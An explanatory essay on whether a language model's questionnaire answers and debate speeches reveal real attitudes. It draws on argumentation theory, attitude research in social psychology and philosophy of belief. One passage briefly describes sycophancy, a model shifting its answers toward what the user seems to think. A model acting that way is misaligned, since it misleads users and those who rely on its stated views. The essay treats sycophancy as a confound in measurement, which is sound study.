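# Can a language model's stated positions reveal its underlying dispositions?

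## Stated positions, attitudes and the problem of inferring one from the other

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. It will usually answer when a user asks for its opinion of a tax or a description of its own character, and researchers have given such programs opinion surveys and personality questionnaires much as they would give them to people. The value of the answers as evidence depends on how stated positions relate to attitudes. A stated position is whatever a speaker or model asserts or defends on a question in a given exchange, for whatever reason. An attitude is a lasting tendency to evaluate something favourably or unfavourably. It is one kind of disposition, which is a tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of circumstances, including some that have never come up. People routinely infer attitudes from stated positions, mostly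 without trouble, but the inference is much less secure with language models.

Suppose one user asks a language model to argue for a congestion charge, a fee that drivers pay to enter a city centre at busy hours, and another user asks it to argue against one. The model writes equally fluent replies, the first about shorter journeys and cleaner air, the second about shopkeepers and low-paid night workers. In ten separate conversations, a researcher then gives the same model the questionnaire item "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre at busy hours", with five options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The model answers "agree" all ten times.

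The two speeches do not show whether the model has a view, since a barrister who argues for whichever side has hired her may still hold a firm opinion about the case. The ten answers show that the model tends to answer "agree" to that sentence with those options, which is a disposition of some sort but not necessarily a view. The tendency might extend to a rewording of the sentence, to advice for a mayor, or to a transport budget that the model drafts, or it might be limited to the questionnaire.

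A model asked about the merits of the congestion charge gives an evaluation, but it may also claim a personality trait ("I am careful") or assert a fact ("traffic fell after the charge came in"). Researchers have different evidence for each. They often know the right answer to a factual question and can check whether the model relies on it elsewhere. For a trait, they can count careful and careless acts. No external standard settles how the model should have judged the charge, and results about traits or facts apply to evaluations only with further argument.

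### How a model comes to give an answer

The part of a language model that lasts from one conversation to the next is its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Developers set the weights by training, and ordinary conversations don't change them. To produce an answer, the model takes in all the text in its context and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The context contains the prompt (the user's question and any instructions from the company running the service) and the model's earlier replies.

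Engineers call the picking step sampling, and the method they choose affects what the ten questionnaire answers can show. They can have the program draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, or always take the most likely one. If it always takes the most likely token, ten runs of one prompt give the same answer, barring small numerical differences in the hardware, and are worth no more than a single run. If it draws at random and "agree" has a probability of 0.97 on this prompt, ten draws will all be "agree" about 74% of the time. Ten matching random draws therefore indicate that the probabilities are heavily concentrated on one option for this exact wording, but they reveal little about other wordings.

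Training usually has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict text written by a vast number of people who disagree about nearly everything, including congestion charges, which is a large part of why it can continue an argument on either side. In the second, post-training, developers shape the model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and ratings of its replies. They may also train it to handle contested questions in particular ways, such as surveying both sides or politely declining to choose. Post-training also gives the model a default persona, or character, typically a helpful and even-tempered assistant, but a prompt can produce a medieval monk or a lobbyist for the motor trade from the same weights. A question about "the model's attitude" could therefore be about everything the weights can produce, only the default assistant, or only one instance, meaning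 the model together with the text it is currently working from.

A session is one conversation, whose earlier text the model can read. Tuesday's user opened a new session, so the model could not see Monday's arguments or its own answer to them. (Some services save notes from past conversations and paste them into new ones; researchers who want separate sessions have to switch this off.) Opposite answers on the two days therefore don't show that the model changed its mind. Likewise, when answers agree across separate sessions, the agreement must come from the weights or from something the prompts have in common.

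### Positions as public commitments

Philosophers who study argument also distinguish what a speaker maintains from what the speaker thinks. In *Fallacies* (1970), Charles Hamblin considered basing a theory of good argument on belief. He chose acceptance instead because he found "believed" too psychological a word, whereas accepting a statement is something a person does in language, where others can observe it. He introduced the commitment store, a running list of the statements a speaker has gone on record as accepting. Hamblin describes the speaker's store as a kind of persona of beliefs which "need not correspond with his real beliefs", in a passage quoted by the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton in *A dialogue model of belief* (2010).

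Walton's own dialogue game, CB, shows how such a store works. When a player makes a statement, it enters that player's store. The player can remove it by saying "no commitment", unless the opponent can show that it follows directly from other statements in the store. If one player asks "Why S?", S enters the hearer's store unless the hearer disowns it at once. The first player to derive her own thesis from the other's store wins, and applying these rules doesn't require knowing what either player believes.

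In this form, the contradiction between Monday and Tuesday disappears, because each session has its own store. Monday's contains the case for the charge and Tuesday's the case against, and each is consistent. Hamblin also remarked that a speaker who is obliged to stay consistent needs a record of earlier commitments. A model has that record within a session, because the transcript is in its context, and it can use it to keep later statements in line with earlier ones. One would expect any competent speaker with a transcript to stay consistent within one conversation, whether or not the speaker held an attitude.

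Walton (1993) explains in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* that the nature of a commitment also depends on the kind of conversation. In a critical discussion, one party defends a thesis and the other raises doubts about it. In a debate, each side tries to win over an audience or a referee. In a negotiation, a commitment gives up some goods or services in the hope of a concession in return, rather than asserting that something is true. A user who asks a model for the case against a charge is asking for something close to a debate speech. Some statements don't commit the speaker at all. *Dialogical Effects of Misquotations* points out that a speaker may quote a statement in order to attack it. Much of a model's output, such as drafts, summaries and lines for characters, doesn't commit the model either, so a researcher who counts every sentence as the model's own position has misidentified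 its positions before trying to infer its attitudes.

Pragma-dialectics is the approach that most firmly avoids inferring attitudes from words. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed this theory of argument in the Netherlands from the 1970s. Under their 2004 definition, which *Belief, Rationality And The “Jurisdiction Of Argumentation”* (2010) discusses, arguing means trying to convince a reasonable critic that a standpoint is acceptable by offering propositions that justify or refute it. A standpoint is a position for or against a proposition that a party takes publicly and must defend if asked. For example, a person who thinks congestion charges work has not taken a standpoint until they say so to someone who doubts it.

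Under their rule of externalization, in a 1984 formulation that Walton quotes, theorists should concern themselves with "expressed opinions and argumentative statements" and not primarily with the thoughts or motives behind them. The rule extends even to disagreement and acceptance, which van Eemeren, Houtlosser and Snoeck Henkemans analyze through speech acts and the specific commitments those acts create, rather than as inner states.

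Other disciplines distinguish positions from attitudes differently. In *Points of view* (1998), Peter Houtlosser compared the standpoint with related concepts, including thesis, conclusion, opinion and attitude, in fields ranging from psychological research on persuasion and reasoning to informal logic and the study of debate. People use these words interchangeably in conversation, but a conclusion is part of a piece of reasoning and may not be held by anyone, while an attitude belongs to a person and should outlast the discussion. A psychologist who measures attitudes and an analyst who tracks standpoints could therefore watch the same debate and disagree about whether anyone had shifted, without either being mistaken.

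Stevens criticizes externalization in *Response to questions*. She grants that one can judge whether premises support a conclusion without knowing what the arguer wanted, but she objects on ethical grounds. Offering someone an argument invites them to weigh reasons, and doing so in bad faith wrongs them. If an interlocutor is being vague on purpose, one may be entitled to stop arguing with him, but if he is struggling to put a thought into words, one may owe him help. Defenders of externalization usually argue that nobody has access to states of mind. Stevens answers that the law and everyday life still have ways of establishing intent, and that it would be absurd to stop asking whether a killer meant to kill just because fingerprints are easier to verify.

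Godden (2010), in *The importance of belief in argumentation*, objects on different grounds. He argues that people resolve a difference of opinion effectively only if the commitments they make in the argument outlast it and govern what they do, for instance by serving as premises in their decisions about how to act. He thinks this happens only when their beliefs change along with their commitments.

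The critics can be set aside for some purposes. A teacher grading the two congestion-charge speeches would not need to know anything about the model's inner workings, so externalization is the right policy there. (Pragma-dialectics does include the discussants' states of mind among the preconditions of a reasonable discussion.) But a researcher who wants to know whether the model favours the charge is asking about what externalization leaves out, and so cannot take the standpoint as the answer. Godden's criterion suggests checking instead whether the model later uses the position, in another session, as a premise in something it does.

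### From commitment to attitude

Walton's 2010 paper proposes a way to infer a speaker's beliefs from their commitments while treating the two as distinct. Its scheme has three premises: the speaker is committed to a proposition, does not easily retract it under critical questioning, and uses it as a premise in practical reasoning (working out what to do). One may then conclude, subject to correction, that the speaker believes the proposition. Because this is an inference to the best explanation, its strength depends on whether something else would explain the commitments equally well.

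He had software in mind as well as people. A designer might want one program to tell another something only if it believed it, but the programmer may be unable to determine what a program believes, so many researchers turned to public commitments. *A dialogue model of belief* also reports a harder problem raised by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge: even if a system's designer could observe the internal states of the participating programs, a sufficiently clever builder could produce a program that passes any test of those states.

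The paper lists eight kinds of evidence for belief, including emphatic assertion, resistance to refutation, giving reasons when asked, and a settled habit of defending the claim. A speaker could satisfy all of them by talk alone except the last, a close tie between the proposition and the speaker's goals or actions. The list is tolerable for people, since few of them will defend something they do not believe at length for weeks. But a model can easily write a competent defence of either side on request, so the same behaviour is weak evidence of what it believes.

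The difference between the two cases is one of probability, and a likelihood ratio expresses it exactly. Let D be the hypothesis that the model has the disposition in question, and E the evidence, here the agreement among its answers. Then

likelihood ratio = P(E | D) / P(E | not D)

where P(E | D) stands for the probability of E if D is true. Multiplying the odds on D before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the ratio is 1 the odds stay where they were, however impressive the evidence may look.

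To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a stable attitude in favour of the charge would produce the observed agreement with probability 0.8. (The probability is below 1 because even a model with the attitude may not agree under every wording.) Suppose also that the only alternative is a tendency to answer "agree" whatever the statement, which would produce the same agreement with probability 0.7. The ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.1, so a researcher who initially gave the attitude a 20% chance should now give it 22%.

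If the researcher reverses half of the items, a supporter of the charge has to agree with "Cities should charge drivers to enter the centre" and disagree with "Driving into the centre should always be free". A model with the attitude still gives coherent answers with probability 0.8. A model with only the habit of agreeing contradicts itself by agreeing with both, so its probability of giving coherent answers is, say, 0.05. Coherent answers are now 16 times as likely with the attitude as with the habit, and they raise the researcher's probability that the model has the attitude from 20% to 80%. Incoherent answers, which have a probability of 0.2 with the attitude and 0.95 with the habit, would lower it to about 5%.

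The ratio rose only because the denominator fell, since agreement was equally likely both times if the model had the attitude. The ten repetitions add little for the same reason. Once the first answer is in, the other nine are about as predictable from a habit as from an attitude, so each further repetition has a ratio close to 1. Multiplying the ratio of 1.1 by itself for each repetition would be correct only if the repetitions were independent tests. A model that follows instructions will write both the Monday and Tuesday speeches with or without an attitude, so their ratio is also close to 1 and they should hardly change anyone's estimate.

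### The rival explanations

The worked example treated the habit of agreeing as the only alternative to an attitude. In practice "not D" covers several rival explanations, and P(E | not D) is the average of the probability of E under each, weighted by plausibility. Suppose that the habit of agreeing has 70% of the weight, and that the other 30% belongs to an answer that the model learned by rote in post-training and that would survive the reversed wordings with probability 0.8. The denominator is then 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.275, and the ratio falls from 16 to about 2.9. Researchers need to name the rivals separately because a test that nearly rules out one may do nothing to rule out another.

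| Rival explanation | How it produces consistent answers | A comparison that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Response bias, a tendency to favour one end of a scale or one labelled option whatever the question | The same option comes out each time | Reverse the wording or shuffle the options |
| Copying earlier text | The previous answers are in the context, and the model continues the pattern | Ask each question in a separate session |
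| Cues in the prompt | Every version of the question hints at the same answer | Remove the hint, or plant the opposite one |
| An assigned role | The prompt gives the model a side or a character, and it keeps to it | Drop the role, or assign a different one |
| A rehearsed answer from training | Post-training instilled a reply to this sort of question, but the reply does not guide action | Set a task in which the position should affect a choice, without raising the question itself |

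The user's apparent opinion is one of the cues that can change a model's answer. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to think or want. A sycophantic model will look consistent as long as the same user keeps asking.

Careful control of the wording, format, options and surrounding conversation can rule out most of the entries in the table. A rehearsed answer is harder to rule out because it is stored in the weights, so it persists across sessions and may well survive paraphrase. An answer is merely rehearsed when the model's tendency extends no further than giving that answer. An answer learned in training could still reflect an attitude, since people get many of their attitudes from parents and newspapers, and training could conceivably give a model a general tendency to favour congestion charges wherever the subject is relevant.

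The same gap occurs in people. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes Kaipeng, a convert to Stoicism who sincerely and repeatedly judges that death is not bad and can recite arguments for this that he finds compelling. Yet on the battlefield he trembles and takes measures to stay alive that duty does not fully explain. Philosophers disagree about what Kaipeng believes, but no one could predict his trembling from his answers to a questionnaire about death, however many times he filled it in.

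Walton gives a more domestic example. Smith has often lectured his wife on how family should come before work. When their daughter falls ill at day care during an important negotiation, he argues for staying in the meeting. His wife takes this as a sign of an unstated commitment to the job. She could be wrong, since one afternoon is a small sample and the deal may have been exceptional. Still, his reaction is stronger evidence than his lectures, because a man who put work first could easily have given the same lectures but would have been less likely to leave the meeting than a man who put family first.

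## How social psychology defines attitudes, and what studies of people found

Since the 1930s, social psychologists have recorded what people say about a subject and then watched how they act. When the two don't match, what we can conclude depends on how we define an attitude.

### Definitions and what they commit one to

Allport (1935), in *Attitudes*, quoted sixteen definitions and found some idea of readiness to respond in all of them. He defined an attitude as "a mental and neural state of readiness, organized through experience", which influences a person's response to everything it concerns. By this definition, an attitude exists in the person between occasions and helps to cause what they do. An attitude is also broader than a habit, which Allport thought was always limited in scope.

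Allport thought that people have many contradictory attitudes, and that their frame of mind when they fill in a scale may reveal only some of them. He cited a meeting of farmers in northern Wisconsin who listened to a persuasive speaker one afternoon and voted unanimously for a milk strike. That evening they heard a speaker with the opposite view and voted unanimously against it. Allport also doubted that a point on a line from "for" to "against" could capture an attitude, since two radicals may be equally opposed to the social order but disagree about how to change it.

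In 1993, Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken defined an attitude less restrictively, as a psychological tendency that a person expresses by evaluating a particular thing with some degree of favour or disfavour. Their definition does not mention a neural state, and it makes evaluation essential. A belief that traffic fell after a congestion charge came in is therefore not an attitude, though it may contribute to one. People can express the tendency in words, feelings or acts, so a questionnaire answer is only one expression of it.

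Other psychologists, including Norbert Schwarz, argue that people construct an attitude when asked for it, from whatever comes to mind. Part of their evidence is that the order of questions affects the answers. Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley reported a 1948 American survey in which just over a third of respondents would let Communist reporters into the United States when that question came first. Nearly three-quarters would do so when they had just been asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, presumably because that question made them think about fairness. On this view, a person gives the same answer twice because the same considerations came to mind both times, which is more likely when a researcher repeats the question word for word.

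The construction view does not explain strong attitudes well. Russell Fazio defines an attitude as an association in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it, and measures its strength by how fast people can say whether they like the thing. Someone who instantly recoils from a spider is unlikely to be assembling a judgement from considerations. The two views could both be right about different attitudes, since people may have a stored evaluation of spiders but improvise one when asked about admitting foreign reporters.

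### A hidden process or a probability

These definitions reflect a disagreement that Melvin DeFleur and Frank Westie set out in 1963. Under what they called the latent process conception, an attitude is a hidden variable inside the person that shapes their observable responses. Allport's state of readiness is an example. Under the probability conception, an attitude is just the probability that a person will respond to something in a given way, and it can be inferred only from responses. Some sociologists, such as Park and Burgess, had already moved in this direction. *Topical Summaries of Current Literature* quotes them as equating an attitude with a pattern of behaviour.

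DeFleur and Westie preferred the probability conception because it stays close to what researchers can observe. Murphy and Murphy had raised a problem with hidden tendencies in *Experimental Social Psychology* (1931), asking how anyone can be sure that a tendency exists if the behaviour never happens. They thought no final answer was yet possible.

The choice of definition affects what counts as a contradiction. If one hidden attitude produces both a person's words and their acts, a mismatch needs explaining. If an attitude is instead the probability of one kind of response, the probability of writing "no" and the probability of turning someone away are separate and need not match. But then a questionnaire can't be used to predict behaviour until someone has measured how the two are related. In the narrowest version of this second definition, a language model's probability of answering "agree"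 to a particular sentence would count as an attitude, and a researcher with access to the model can measure it directly.

Donald Campbell, also writing in 1963, classed attitudes, along with habits, as acquired behavioural dispositions, which people retain from experience and which guide their later responses. He thought that one could describe the same disposition either as a way of seeing the world or as a tendency to respond to it, and could diagnose it from talk as well as from action. On this view, the disposition produces both talk and action, so talk is neither a privileged report on the disposition nor a mere substitute for action. Some of these responses come more easily than others, and Campbell used this point to reinterpret the most famous study in the field.

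### LaPiere's journey

Between 1930 and 1932, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States by car with a young Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Chinese people. They stopped at 67 hotels, auto-camps and tourist homes and 184 restaurants and cafés. Only one of the 251 establishments, an auto-camp, refused them, and LaPiere judged that 72 of the restaurants had treated them with more than ordinary consideration. Six months later he wrote to the establishments asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118, or 92%, said no. He also wrote to places they had not visited and received similar answers, so the visits probably had not caused the refusals.

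The study has serious flaws. About half of the establishments did not reply. Dillehay pointed out in 1973 that the person who answered the letter may not have been the one who had served the couple, so the study may have compared one person's words with another's acts. The letter asked about a whole category of people, whereas the clerk saw two well-dressed, smiling guests with a white professor. Nearly every establishment served the couple, so there was almost no variation in behaviour for a questionnaire to predict.

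LaPiere may not have measured attitudes at all. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, classify the answers to his letter as stated intentions, because he asked what the establishment would do, not how its owner felt about Chinese people. They use "literal inconsistency" for people failing to do what they said they would, and "evaluative inconsistency" for a general attitude failing to predict a particular act. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that LaPiere's readers have misunderstood him. He took a true attitude to be the tendency to act, so he saw the gap as one between attitudes and questionnaires, and he warned against assuming that the questionnaire had measured the attitude.

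Campbell denied that the hoteliers had been inconsistent. Turning away two polite people standing at the desk is awkward and may cause a scene, while writing "no" to a stranger is easy. A moderately prejudiced hotelier would therefore refuse by letter and give way in person. In Campbell's sense, a hotelier would be inconsistent only if he accepted Chinese guests by letter, where refusing was easy, and turned them away at the desk, where it was hard. Only one establishment had refused the couple, so at most one could have shown that pattern, and LaPiere's design had little chance of detecting it.

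That also means LaPiere's data do not test Campbell's explanation. Ralph Minard's study of coal miners, which Campbell also discussed, comes closer to testing it. Minard estimated that about 20% of white miners treated black miners as equals both underground and in town, about 20% did so in neither place, and about 60% did so underground but not in town. Miners who treated black miners as equals only in town would have counted against Campbell's explanation, but Minard's three estimates already add up to 100%. However, he based these figures on his impressions as an observer rather than on a count.

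Howerton, Meltzer and Olson found the same contrast between remote and direct requests in a 2012 study described by Ajzen and colleagues. They emailed bed and breakfasts to ask about a honeymoon stay. Owners declined or ignored more requests that appeared to come from a man with a male partner than from a man with a female partner, but the study found no such difference for women. Every owner the researchers telephoned accepted, whatever the caller's apparent orientation. This again fits the idea that refusing is harder in direct conversation, although they telephoned a different sample of establishments from the one they emailed.

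If Campbell is right, a stated refusal is evidence about the speaker's disposition, because it places the speaker somewhere on a scale. Predicting what they will do in a new situation also requires measuring how difficult that situation is. Someone with only the 118 letters would have predicted 118 refusals, and almost all of those predictions would have been wrong.

### The dispute over prediction

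In the 1930s, Stephen Corey measured students' attitudes toward cheating at the start of a semester and later gave them chances to cheat by letting them mark their own tests. He found virtually no correlation between attitude and cheating. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. By the late 1960s, researchers had published at least 45 studies that measured a verbal attitude and observed related behaviour.

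Allan Wicker reviewed this research in 1969 and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30 and often near zero. At 0.30, the attitude accounts for 9% of the variation in behaviour. Wicker concluded that there was little evidence for stable, underlying attitudes that influence both what people say and what they do. The correlations alone don't establish this, because a low correlation may also mean that either measure is poor or that the researcher compared an answer with an act it doesn't correspond to.

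Many psychologists first suspected that people's answers hid attitudes they thought others would disapprove of, so researchers tried disguised questionnaires and bodily signs such as sweating palms. Ajzen and colleagues recount that the few studies that checked found disguised measures predicted behaviour worse than open ones, and that many of the bodily measures seemed to register arousal rather than liking or disliking.

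In 1977, Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that a measure of attitude predicts behaviour better when both measures concern the same target, action, context and time. Someone's attitude to religion, for example, is a poor guide to whether they will give money to a particular church on a particular Sunday. Asking about their attitude to making that donation would predict it better. In the studies they reviewed, the closeness of the match correlated at 0.83 with how strongly attitude and behaviour were related.

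That figure comes from comparing studies that also differed in other ways. Stephen Kraus provided stronger evidence in 1995 with a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, of eight studies that varied only how closely the attitude matched the behaviour. Attitudes to a behaviour correlated with it at 0.54, while general attitudes to the object of that behaviour correlated with it at only 0.13.

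One can also match the measures in the other direction by keeping the general attitude and broadening the behaviour. In 1974 Fishbein and Ajzen measured attitudes to religion and asked participants which of 100 religious behaviours they performed. The attitudes generally predicted individual behaviours poorly, but they correlated with the total at between 0.61 and 0.71. The arithmetic shows how this can happen. If an attitude correlates at r with each of k behaviours, and the behaviours correlate with one another at an average of c, then its correlation with their total (with each behaviour put on the same scale) is

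k·r / √(k + k(k − 1)·c)

As an invented example, if an attitude has a correlation of 0.15 with each behaviour (r), and any two behaviours have a correlation of 0.05 with each other (c), the attitude's correlation with the total is about 0.39 for ten behaviours and 0.61 for a hundred. Chance circumstances that affect each act, such as a wet Sunday or an empty wallet, largely cancel out in the total, while the attitude's small influence adds up.

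Adding up acts also gives a better measure of what researchers set out to study. Ajzen and colleagues argue that no single act captures discrimination, however reliably researchers record it. Some of the studies Wicker reviewed tested a broad attitude with odd acts. One looked at whether white participants would sign a petition for longer library hours after seeing a black or a white person sign it or refuse to. However, the 1974 study used self-reports of religious behaviour, so part of its high correlation may reflect a tendency to describe oneself consistently.

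Ajzen built the matching rule into the theory of planned behaviour, which he proposed in 1985. It holds that people act on intentions, and that an intention to do something depends on three things: their attitude to doing it, whether they think that people who matter to them would approve, and how far they feel able to do it. In its usual statistical form,

intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × perceived approval + w₃ × perceived control

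where researchers estimate the weights w from data for each behaviour. Perceived control can also predict the behaviour directly, since people sometimes fail to do what they intend because they can't. Someone may like the idea of cycling to work and have a family that approves, yet not intend to do it because there is no safe road.

Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner pooled 185 studies of the theory in 2001 and found an average correlation of about 0.47 between intention and behaviour, which is 22% of the variation. The theory as a whole explained 31% of the variation in behaviour when participants reported it themselves but 21% when researchers observed it or used objective records. The first figure is partly a comparison of statements with other statements. (Researchers have since given planned-behaviour questionnaires to language models, where the same distinction applies.)

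A correlation does not show that the intention caused the behaviour. Festinger (1964), in *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, complained that only a few studies had checked whether people acted differently after a change of attitude, and that the results were somewhat contrary to expectations. In 2006, Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. Intentions shifted by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, about half as much. So intentions do seem to influence behaviour, although it is easier to get people to state a new intention than to act on it.

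In the 1990s, psychologists resumed the search for measures that don't depend on what people are willing to say. They turned to implicit measures, which infer an evaluation from the speed or pattern of responses. The best known, the Implicit Association Test, times people as they sort words and pictures with two keys. For example, one ethnic group might share a key with pleasant words in the first round and with unpleasant words in the second. The difference in speed between the rounds is supposed to reveal an association that the person may not admit to or even know about.

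In a 2009 meta-analysis, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found that scores on the Implicit Association Test had an average correlation of 0.27 with behaviour and other outcomes, compared with 0.36 for ordinary self-reports. In 2013, Frederick Oswald and colleagues estimated the test's correlation at about 0.15 for ethnic and racial bias. Implicit measures may add information on subjects where people guard their answers, but these correlations are too low to justify treating a test score as a person's true attitude and checking their statements against it.

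### Answers without attitudes

Both sides in the dispute over prediction generally assumed that respondents had some attitude to measure. Philip Converse, a political scientist, doubted this for much of the American public. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), he used a survey that asked the same people the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, and ten in twenty would have done so by chance.

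Converse tested whether people were changing their minds by comparing answers two years apart with answers four years apart. If opinions drifted steadily, the correlation would be lower over the longer period. A correlation of 0.4 over each two-year step, for instance, would give 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16, over four years. But on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, answers correlated about as strongly over four years as over two. This is what one would expect if some people never changed their minds and the others answered more or less at random each time.

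If a proportion s of people give stable answers and the rest choose between two answers at random, with equal probability, the expected proportion who give the same answer in two interviews is s + (1 − s)/2. If 65% do so, s is 0.3, so 70% of people would be answering without having an opinion. Such answers became known as nonattitudes. Converse thought people gave them because they felt they should say something when an interviewer asked.

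Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that bad questions would produce the same pattern. Suppose that everyone has a stable attitude and that each answer equals the attitude plus a random error, independent from one interview to the next. The correlation between any two interviews is then

variance of attitudes / (variance of attitudes + variance of errors)

and it stays the same however far apart the interviews are, just as Converse had found. When Achen corrected for the errors, the underlying attitudes looked very stable. The errors were also not much larger among people with less education or interest in politics, and he concluded that the fault lay mainly in vague questions. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found that averaging many questions on an issue gave much more stable scores than any single question, for the same reason that a hundred religious acts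 are easier to predict than one.

A weakness of Achen's correction is that it counts every temporary fluctuation as error. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed in 1992 that some fluctuations are real. They argued that on most issues, most people hold a mixture of conflicting considerations rather than a single fixed opinion, and answer by averaging the few that come to mind. In their study, interviewers asked people what they were thinking about as they answered, and those who mentioned conflicting considerations were more likely to change their answer later.

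This account can also reproduce Converse's figure. Suppose that 70% of each person's considerations favour one side, and that each person draws three at random and goes with the majority. They would choose the favoured side 78% of the time and give the same answer in two interviews about 66% of the time, which matches Converse's figure of roughly thirteen in twenty. These people lean towards one side, though they have no fixed position and don't answer purely at random. One interview can easily miss that lean.

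The headline agreement rate therefore can't show which of the three accounts is right. Asking each person many times would help if the answers were independent, since someone with a lean would favour one side over time and someone tossing a coin would not, but people remember their earlier answers. A researcher can ask a language model the same question in a thousand separate sessions and estimate its lean quite precisely, though only for that wording and those options. Answers to Hyman and Sheatsley's question about reporters show how much responses can shift when the preceding question changes.

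### Reading an attitude into an assigned essay

People who judge stated positions also make errors. In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) studied how readers infer an author's view from a text. They predicted that readers would consider whether the author had chosen the position, especially if it was unpopular. Readers can learn a lot about an author from a freely chosen defence of an unpopular cause, but they should learn little from one written under orders.

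In their first experiment, 51 students at Duke University read a short essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly an exam answer by a student at another university. The researchers had written the essays themselves, at roughly C+ quality. Depending on the booklet, the exam question told the author to criticise Castro, told him to defend Castro, or let him choose. The Duke students then estimated the author's true attitude by predicting his answers to ten statements, which gave a total score from 10 (most anti-Castro) to 70 (most pro-Castro).

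The second experiment presented the essay as the opening of a college debate, in which the team's adviser had either assigned a side or left the choice to the speaker. In the third, 121 students heard a recorded speech for or against racial segregation by a speaker with either a Northern or a Southern accent. They also heard the experimenter give the speaker a list of ready-made arguments, to make clear that he need not have thought of them himself. The scale ran from 15 (most in favour of segregation) to 105 (most opposed).

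| Average rating of the author's true attitude | Chose to argue for | Chose to argue against | Assigned to argue for | Assigned to argue against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam essay (high = pro-Castro) | 59.62 | 17.38 | 44.10 | 22.87 |
| Castro, debate speech (high = pro-Castro) | 57.67 | 22.89 | 41.33 | 23.74 |
| Segregation, Northern speaker (low = pro-segregation) | 37.65 | 90.06 | 59.73 | 89.50 |
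| Segregation, Southern speaker (low = pro-segregation) | 28.88 | 80.80 | 47.87 | 73.15 |

The students took the assignment into account. In the exam experiment, the gap between the ratings for the two essays fell from about 42 points under free choice to 21 when the essay was assigned, and in the other rows the gap shrank to between 49% and 57% of its free-choice size. But if an author would have written whichever essay the instructor demanded, the assigned essay has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the gap should have disappeared. The prediction about unpopular positions had less support. It held clearly in the debate experiment and for the Northern speaker, but the exam experiment did not confirm it statistically, and the Southern speaker's results did not fit it.

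Inattention doesn't explain the remaining gap. In the debate experiment, readers of the assigned pro-Castro speech recognized that the speaker had little choice, rating the speaker's freedom at 2.08 on average on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also had some participants write an assigned essay themselves before judging someone else's, and this had no systematic effect on their ratings. In the segregation experiment, listeners attributed a general political outlook to the speaker based on a speech he had delivered on request, including views on matters it had not mentioned, such as trade unions and the powers of the federal government.

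The readers' inferences are partly defensible. An author could in principle have refused, and even one who complied chose which arguments to use and how forcefully to put them, which may reveal something about his views. Readers did use such clues when an author departed from his instructions. They rated a balanced speech as more pro-Castro when the adviser had asked for an anti-Castro one (around 40 on average) than when he had asked for a pro-Castro one (33.00). They seemed to treat the failure to comply as a sign of the speaker's real sympathies, which is sensible because the instruction can't explain the departure from it. Even so, they judged the speaker who was asked for a pro-Castro speech and gave a balanced one to be more pro-Castro than speakers who had attacked Castro as instructed.

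The researchers wrote the essays themselves, so there was no real author's attitude to compare with the ratings, and the experiments alone cannot show how wrong the readers were. To address this, Glenn Reeder, Garth Fletcher and Keith Furman had participants in a 1989 study rate essays that other participants had written to order. The ratings were closer to the positions in the essays than to the writers' stated views. According to a teaching page from Carleton College's *Possible Explanations*, researchers using the Jones and Harris design have found the same effect for more than thirty years, and on issues other than Castro. Psychologists call it correspondence bias, the tendency to infer a disposition that matches an act even when the situation is enough to explain the act.

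Jones and Harris expected the effect to disappear if the speaker merely read out a text under strong external pressure, because he would then have no freedom to reveal anything. Daniel Gilbert and Edward Jones later showed that it can persist even then. In their 1986 experiments, participants signalled which of two prepared answers, one liberal and one conservative, another person should read aloud. The participants still rated the reader as more liberal or more conservative according to the answers they themselves had picked. Similarly, someone who asks a language model to argue against a congestion charge has picked the side, but will probably still get some impression that the model opposes the charge.

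## Philosophical accounts of attitudes and the evidence each requires

Inferring an attitude from what a speaker says treats the speech as evidence of something else, and philosophers disagree about what that is. Some think it is a pattern in what the speaker would do, while others think it is an internal state that produces the pattern. Ten matching answers can therefore be some evidence of an attitude on one account and almost none on another.

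Philosophers use "attitude" more broadly than psychologists. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes propositional attitudes as ways of relating to a proposition, something that can be true or false. A person can believe that traffic will fall, want it to fall, or suppose that it will fall to see what would follow. Most philosophical work on these attitudes concerns belief, and not every test for belief applies to favouring a congestion charge, which is roughly a belief that the charge is good combined with a desire for the city to have one.

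### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as believers characteristically do. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, gives the example of someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. She would say so if asked and refuse to wear them (behavioural dispositions), feel revolted on seeing a pair (an experiential disposition), and think less of the taste of a friend who wore them (a cognitive disposition). On his view, having the belief is just having this pattern of dispositions, and her brain matters only because it sustains the pattern. Being an extravert, similarly, is just tending to act, think and feel as extraverts do.

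The dispositions that make up a belief hold only if nothing interferes. A woman who thinks dungarees are unattractive might not say so to a sensitive friend who is proud of a new pair, and she might even wear dungarees herself to put off an unwanted suitor. Schwitzgebel counts her readiness to wear them in that situation as part of the belief. So one contrary act need not count against a belief if the circumstances explain it.

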